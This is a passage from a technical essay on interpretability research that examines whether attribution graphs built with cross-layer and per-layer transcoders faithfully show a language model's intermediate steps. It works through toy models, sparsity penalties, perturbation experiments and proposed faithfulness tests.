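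These figures probably overstate the problem for cross-layer transcoders. These autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active, so when one feature drops out, another usually takes its place. In a pair without this rule, where every feature with a positive score counts as active, the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the change. Cross-layer transcoders don't fix the number of active features either, but each feature jumps from zero to its own threshold when it switches on, so the true figure, which Li didn't measure, may lie in between.

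Li also tried to repair the graph by predicting every feature's new score and recalculating which features would be active. On one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the typical error in predicted feature activity from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li used the improved predictions to estimate how the model's choice between two verb forms would change, the estimates were worse than the standard graph's. The features that switched between active and inactive implied a larger change than the model made. Many features that nearly became active are therefore likely to be peripheral to the answer, and a reader with a long list of them would still need a question to sort them by.

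### When a wrong label matters

Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, thought a feature represented sums ending in 5 when it represented the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9. A label is a prediction about when a feature will be active, and a wrong label matters if the right one would give a different answer to the question. Under either label, the feature should be active on 36 + 59, so an explanation of that one answer can still be correct. Only under the wrong label should it be active on 37 + 58, where the sum also ends in 5 but the final digits are 7 and 8. Anyone who uses the graph for 36 + 59 to explain how the model solves 37 + 58 will be wrong about a central step, because the model has to use a different feature for that sum.

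Correctly labeling a feature as responding to "6 and 9" lets us predict that the model will get the final digit wrong if we suppress the features for either number, but not what it will answer instead. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, which would fit if it had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, even though 6 + 6 ends in 2.

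Addition is also an unusually easy case. Researchers can run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues used this to catch their mistakes, which included confusing features for approximate sums at different scales. They had also found it hard to tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the texts they had looked at. They expect labelling to be much harder for refusals, which have no such complete list of inputs. They also say their labels are typically too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.

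They also find that imperfect labels are good enough to reveal a lot of structure in a graph, which is plausible if most labelling errors are peripheral to the questions they ask. Suppose, though, that a feature labelled "harmful request" actually responds to any mention of weapons. The error doesn't affect an explanation of why the model refused a request to build a bomb but not one to bake a cake, but it is central if the reader wants to know whether the model recognized that the request was harmful. A question about the history of the bomb would expose the mistake, because the feature would respond to it even though the question is harmless.

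## Correct outputs from the wrong steps, and what interventions can test

A wrong label doesn't change a graph's arrows, but the arrows can also be wrong, even if the transcoder reproduces the model's MLP outputs almost perfectly and the graph scores well.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes what a circuit computes from the algorithm it uses. Matching a model's behaviour is necessary for matching its algorithm but doesn't guarantee it, and the field has no unified way to measure how well the algorithms match. A controlled experiment in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Researchers trained a transcoder on a model whose true features they knew. Its normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees.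 A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures.

### Two steps redrawn as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates the problem in a model simple enough to check by hand. The model takes four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The researchers set the weights themselves, so they knew every step. The first layer has four neurons:

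e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the values of e through h, as they should, but they also wrote the value of i directly.

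This is possible because one feature can recognize a whole combination of inputs. For example,

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such features, one for each combination that makes the expression true, add up to i in every case. The trained CLT used a similar lookup table with eight features, four for the true combinations and four that were active when one of the XORs was false.

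A graph drawn from this CLT would have arrows from the inputs to e, f, g and h, and separate arrows from the inputs to i. But the model's second layer takes only e to h as input. When the researchers cut the connection between the two layers, the model stopped working, which wouldn't have happened if the arrows to i were right. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data represented this step correctly.

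The lookup table and the model can still give different outputs on inputs outside the training data. Suppose a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1. In the model, e is 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i is 1. None of the four lookup features exceeds 0, so the lookup table gives 0 for i. Testing unusual inputs is therefore useful, but passing such a test wouldn't prove that the steps match, because different steps can produce the same outputs. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers.

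### Why sparsity penalties reward the shortcut

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use to keep features sparse charges each active feature

tanh(c × ‖D‖ × a)

where a is the feature's activity, c is a constant, and ‖D‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined length is √N rather than N.

When c × a = 1, two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. One feature that writes to both layers has a penalty of tanh(√2), or about 0.89. If both arrangements reconstruct the outputs equally well, training will favour the single feature, whether or not the model takes two steps. The gap between the penalties grows with the number of layers, because tanh levels off.

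With ten XOR pairs instead of two, a lookup table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features to cover the true cases. The penalty wouldn't prevent this shortcut, because it applies only to active features and just one of the 1,024 would be active at a time. The limit is the size of the transcoder. Even millions of features can't cover every combination that occurs in language, so shortcuts are presumably most common where the same combinations recur often.

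The researchers propose penalizing each layer's decoder separately, which would remove the reduction in the penalty. They also suggest limiting how many layers a feature can write to, though it could still skip steps within that range.

### A feature for something the model never learned

Per-layer transcoders are not immune. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that asks readers to treat its results with low confidence, describes a one-layer model that takes the absolute value of each number in a vector. It does so with two neurons per number:

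|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On varied data, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated vector, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that vector, although the model processes it like any other input. The new feature reduced total activity because it could replace three others. Whether such features formed depended on the product of the vector's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

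A simplified version of the feature is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which writes its value to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated vector it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If x₂ rises to 1.1, the model gives 1, 1.1, 1, but the feature gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. So an explanation based on this feature has the right output for the wrong reason. The first output is 1 because x₁ is 1, and the other two inputs have nothing to do with it.

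### Evidence from language models

The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody has a complete list of the true steps in one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes its evidence as preliminary. It reports that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in much the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the most likely next token came from the first two layers with a CLT, but they were spread fairly evenly across the layers with per-layer transcoders.

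This is to be expected if CLTs skip steps, but also if they work as intended. A CLT is supposed to represent a repeated concept once, where it first appears. Ameisen and colleagues observe that the residual stream vector in their 18-layer model gets longer from layer to layer, as it does in several other models. Because the model rescales the whole vector before using it, earlier information fades unless later layers amplify it by repeating it. A CLT therefore loses little by merging that amplification into one early feature.

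A more telling case is the MIT License, a software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one group of features for forms of "sell" and another for present-tense verbs in lists together produce the word. In the CLT graph, the features behind "sell" connect mostly to features for individual words in the first two layers, as if the model were reciting.

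The researchers found the present-tense features active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Moderately suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. So Gemma seems to have a general representation that the CLT graph omits, but the experiment doesn't show that the model forms it in the way the per-layer graph suggests. The researchers also acknowledge that the CLT graph might be right about the original licence, and that the extra structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

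The Copenhagen prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", raises the same difficulty. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the reinforcement occurs in the language model, but they don't establish that it does.

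Addition may be another example. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup features, such as one for "6 and 9". Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because training rewards preserving information but not its shape. Ameisen and colleagues see less conflict, and regard their features as more and less precise versions of the trigonometric method. If the model does use a single trigonometric rule, the separate lookup features hide it.

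### When a shortened chain is harmless

One could defend a shortened chain as an ordinary abstraction, since "Copenhagen features promoted 'Denmark'" is true with or without a loop in between.

That defence depends on how a reader interprets the arrow. An edge is by definition a direct effect, one that doesn't pass through any other feature. The inputs in the toy model did promote i, though not directly, so a cautious reader can settle for the weaker claim that they promoted it.

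The weaker claim is enough for questions about how a chain's input relates to its output. A reader can correctly learn from the toy model's CLT graph that all four inputs matter and which combinations make the output true. The shorter graph for the Copenhagen prompt could also explain why the model answered "Denmark" rather than "Sweden".

Identifying the right input words isn't enough if the question is about the intermediate steps. Such questions include whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it, what would happen if a researcher edited an intermediate result, and how the model would handle an unfamiliar case. In the licence example, both graphs might correctly identify the words that led to "sell" but suggest opposite answers about whether the model would continue a new licence grammatically. For a reader asking that question, a mistake about the intermediate step is central,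 and a quasi-factivist can't excuse it by pointing to a low reconstruction error.

For the same reason, a direct arrow between "Dallas" and "Austin" in a CLT graph doesn't show that the model skipped the state. The arrow might be a real shortcut or two steps merged into one. A Texas feature that does appear is better evidence than a missing one, because the penalty favours leaving it out. It still isn't proof, since Olah's transcoder added a feature with no counterpart in the model.

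### What the perturbation experiments measured

Experiments on the original model can settle some of these questions. Researchers can change a feature and check whether the effects match the graph, but a CLT complicates this because each feature writes to many layers. If they added a feature's vectors to every layer while the model ran, layer 3 would respond to the change in layer 2 and also receive an added vector that already included that response. The effect would then be counted twice.

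Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs there would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. Only later layers respond freely. An alternative, "iterative patching", also recalculates the features within the range, which captures more of the change's effects but lets errors accumulate.

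One experiment set each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts to zero in turn and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order. Few pairs of features had a large calculated influence and no effect, or the reverse. So influence in the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others in the model. But the comparison used absolute values, so it can't show whether the graph correctly identifies effects as positive or negative. The few exceptions could also include the step that a particular explanation depends on.

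A second experiment tested the corrected copy as a whole. The researchers made the same change to the copy and to the original model, with attention fixed in both, and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These numbers fit together. If two changes have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance between them, as a share of their squared length, is

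2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

So most of the disagreement at that point could come from direction rather than size.

The discrepancies then compound over later layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can go catastrophically wrong. Larger CLTs did worse on size and showed signs of doing slightly worse on direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales a vector that has grown and the corrected copy doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their error was smaller after one layer but built up slightly faster in the largest versions.

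Explanations often cover many layers. A claim that "Dallas" led to "Austin" by way of Texas may start near the bottom of the model and end at the top, and the copy is least reliable over that distance. But this reliability is an average, so a particular long path can still be right, and researchers have to test the path itself to find out.

### Tests that are nearly impossible to fail

Suppose feature A promotes feature B, B promotes C, and C promotes the output. Researchers suppress A in the original model, and B weakens. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this result is nearly guaranteed, so it is weak evidence for the arrow from A to B.

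If the edge from A to B is 6, removing A's decoder vectors from the residual stream lowers B's input by 6, because B reads the same stream through the same weights. This is certain if attention is frozen and the patched range ends at the layer where B reads. It would happen even if the original model made no use of B, because B's activity is only a measurement that the transcoder takes of the residual stream, not a part of that model.

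The main test is whether the change carries through to C and the output. That depends on the original model's MLPs, which might not respond to B or might respond to it differently. Part of the 0.72 correlation may also come from direct edges, because the experiment included every feature downstream of the removed one.

A graph can correctly predict how an intervention changes the output and still have the wrong steps, as the Boolean model shows. When a and c are true and b and d are false, a lookup feature recognizes the input and writes 1 to e, g and i. If we suppress the feature in both layers, the patch itself sets i to 0. If we suppress it only in the first layer, e and g fall to 0, and the real second layer computes i as ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. Both results agree with the one-step graph, even though that graph is false.

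The published case studies have other weaknesses besides frozen attention. Researchers usually perturb a whole supernode and check only whether other supernodes become more or less active. A supernode can pass this test because of one of its members, even if the arrows from the others are wrong.

They also try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. If, in an extreme case, they tried 17 ranges and each had an independent 10% chance of giving a convincing result for irrelevant reasons, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83%. Real ranges overlap, so the true risk is lower, but the search still makes a convincing result easier to get. Predicting the layer from the graph would be more convincing. In the acronym case, for example, Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13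 and then shrink, because those features act mainly through features in layer 13 and later.

Researchers also have to choose how strong to make the intervention. To get a clear change in the output, they often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity, or add absent features at well above their usual level. In the acronym case, reversing the single feature for writing an A in second place had only a minor effect on "DAG", and the effect became clear at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of the real mechanism, so a stronger intervention makes up for the missing part. This is plausible, especially since the group for writing an initial D has six features. But a strong intervention may also disturb unrelated parts of the model, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

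*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a specified set of interventions and an error tolerance, and the interventions must produce states like those the model was trained to handle. Edits to a concept must stay within the range of activity seen in practice or sampled in training. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so most of the suppression experiments, which push features below zero, would fall outside that range.

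### Separating two steps from one

A better experiment changes the intermediate result and leaves the input alone. In the Boolean model, we can let the first layer run normally and then erase e to h just before the second layer reads them. We can also do the opposite, and supply e = 1 and g = 1 on an input for which the expression is false. The two accounts then predict different values of i:

| Intervention | If the model takes two steps | If it takes one step |
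|---|---|---|
| None, on a true input | 1 | 1 |
| Suppress the lookup feature | 0 | 0 |
| Erase e to h before the second layer | 0 | 1 |
| Insert e = g = 1 on an input with a = b and c = d | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows can't separate the accounts, and the last two can.

For a language model, a researcher could compare the Dallas prompt with the same prompt about Oakland, which calls for "Sacramento". The intermediate result is whatever represents the state. It shouldn't come from the CLT being tested, since the CLT may have merged that step with another. It could come from a per-layer transcoder, or from the average difference between prompts about many Texan cities and prompts about many Californian ones. Without averaging over cities, the swap would also replace information about Dallas itself.

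The researcher would run the Dallas prompt, replace the Texas part of the residual stream with the California part at layers chosen on other prompts, and let all later computation, including attention, run freely. Suppose the score for "Austin" normally exceeds the score for "Sacramento" by 4. If the model goes through the state, it should now answer "Sacramento", and the gap should be about −4. If it goes straight from the city to the capital, it should still answer "Austin", and the gap should stay near +4. A gap near 0 would point to a mixture of the two routes. Gemma-2-2B appears to use both, so its gap would probably lie between −4 and +4.

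A swap with another Texan city, such as Houston, would be a sensible control, because the answer should stay the same. Both components should keep the strength they have on real prompts. If the answer changes only when they are set far above that strength, the result is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

The same design would suit the Copenhagen prompt. Researchers would remove the Denmark representation from the middle layers and measure the Copenhagen representation in later layers. If the two reinforce each other, the Copenhagen representation should weaken. If the early Copenhagen features instead write directly to later layers, as in the CLT graph, it should hardly change.

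### Later checks and training for faithfulness

Researchers at other organizations have reproduced many of the original findings, so these are probably not peculiar to Anthropic's models or code. But most of the replications also used transcoders and could share the same distortions. When Goodfire used CLTs to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, it found useful features that respond to narrow ranges of years. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, this result differs somewhat from that of an earlier study using another method, probably because of how sparse transcoders represent computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to an image generator and checks its copy of the model by replacing 32 MLPs at once, without error corrections, on 512 prompts. This is a demanding test of the outputs but not of individual steps. No independent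 group seems to have repeated Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation measurements on a CLT.

Other researchers have measured faithfulness one layer at a time with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value model, the true Jacobian on the repeated vector is nonzero only on the diagonal, since each output depends only on its own input. The false feature adds nonzero entries off the diagonal because it makes each of the first three outputs also depend on the other two inputs.

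Olah therefore suggests penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing them in full would take too much computation, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the false feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. A transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian with little effect on sparsity. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, its Jacobian will include traces of those purposes, which an explanation can ignore.

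A penalty on each layer's Jacobian might also help with skipped steps. In the Boolean model, i rises by 1 when e rises by 1 on a true input. A CLT with no active second-layer features has a derivative of 0 there, so the penalty would count against the shortcut. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Olah's experiment involved only one layer.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the model's less well than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Nearly all of the match the transcoders did achieve came from features that closely resembled single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons much harder to interpret than transcoder features, so more faithful explanations may be harder to read.

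*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, tries a different kind of replacement, made of units that each apply a small linear transformation when active, whereas a transcoder feature always writes the same vector. On one layer of the 18-layer model, these units matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and the transcoders seemed to get worse as they grew. One reason is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions. The results are preliminary, and some of the transformations are hard to interpret.

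*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains for internal agreement more directly. The adapters are sparse additions that help a base model reproduce a 7-billion-parameter version trained for reasoning. To check the intermediate states, the researchers replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with adapter layers and measured how much its predictions changed. Without a "bridging" term in the training objective, the adapters' internal states stayed numerically close to the target's, but the mixed model's predictions became much worse. So closeness at each layer wasn't enough for the remaining layers to use those states correctly. The same check would be useful for a CLT, but a lookup table that writes the right values at every layer, like the one in the Boolean model, would pass it on familiar inputs.
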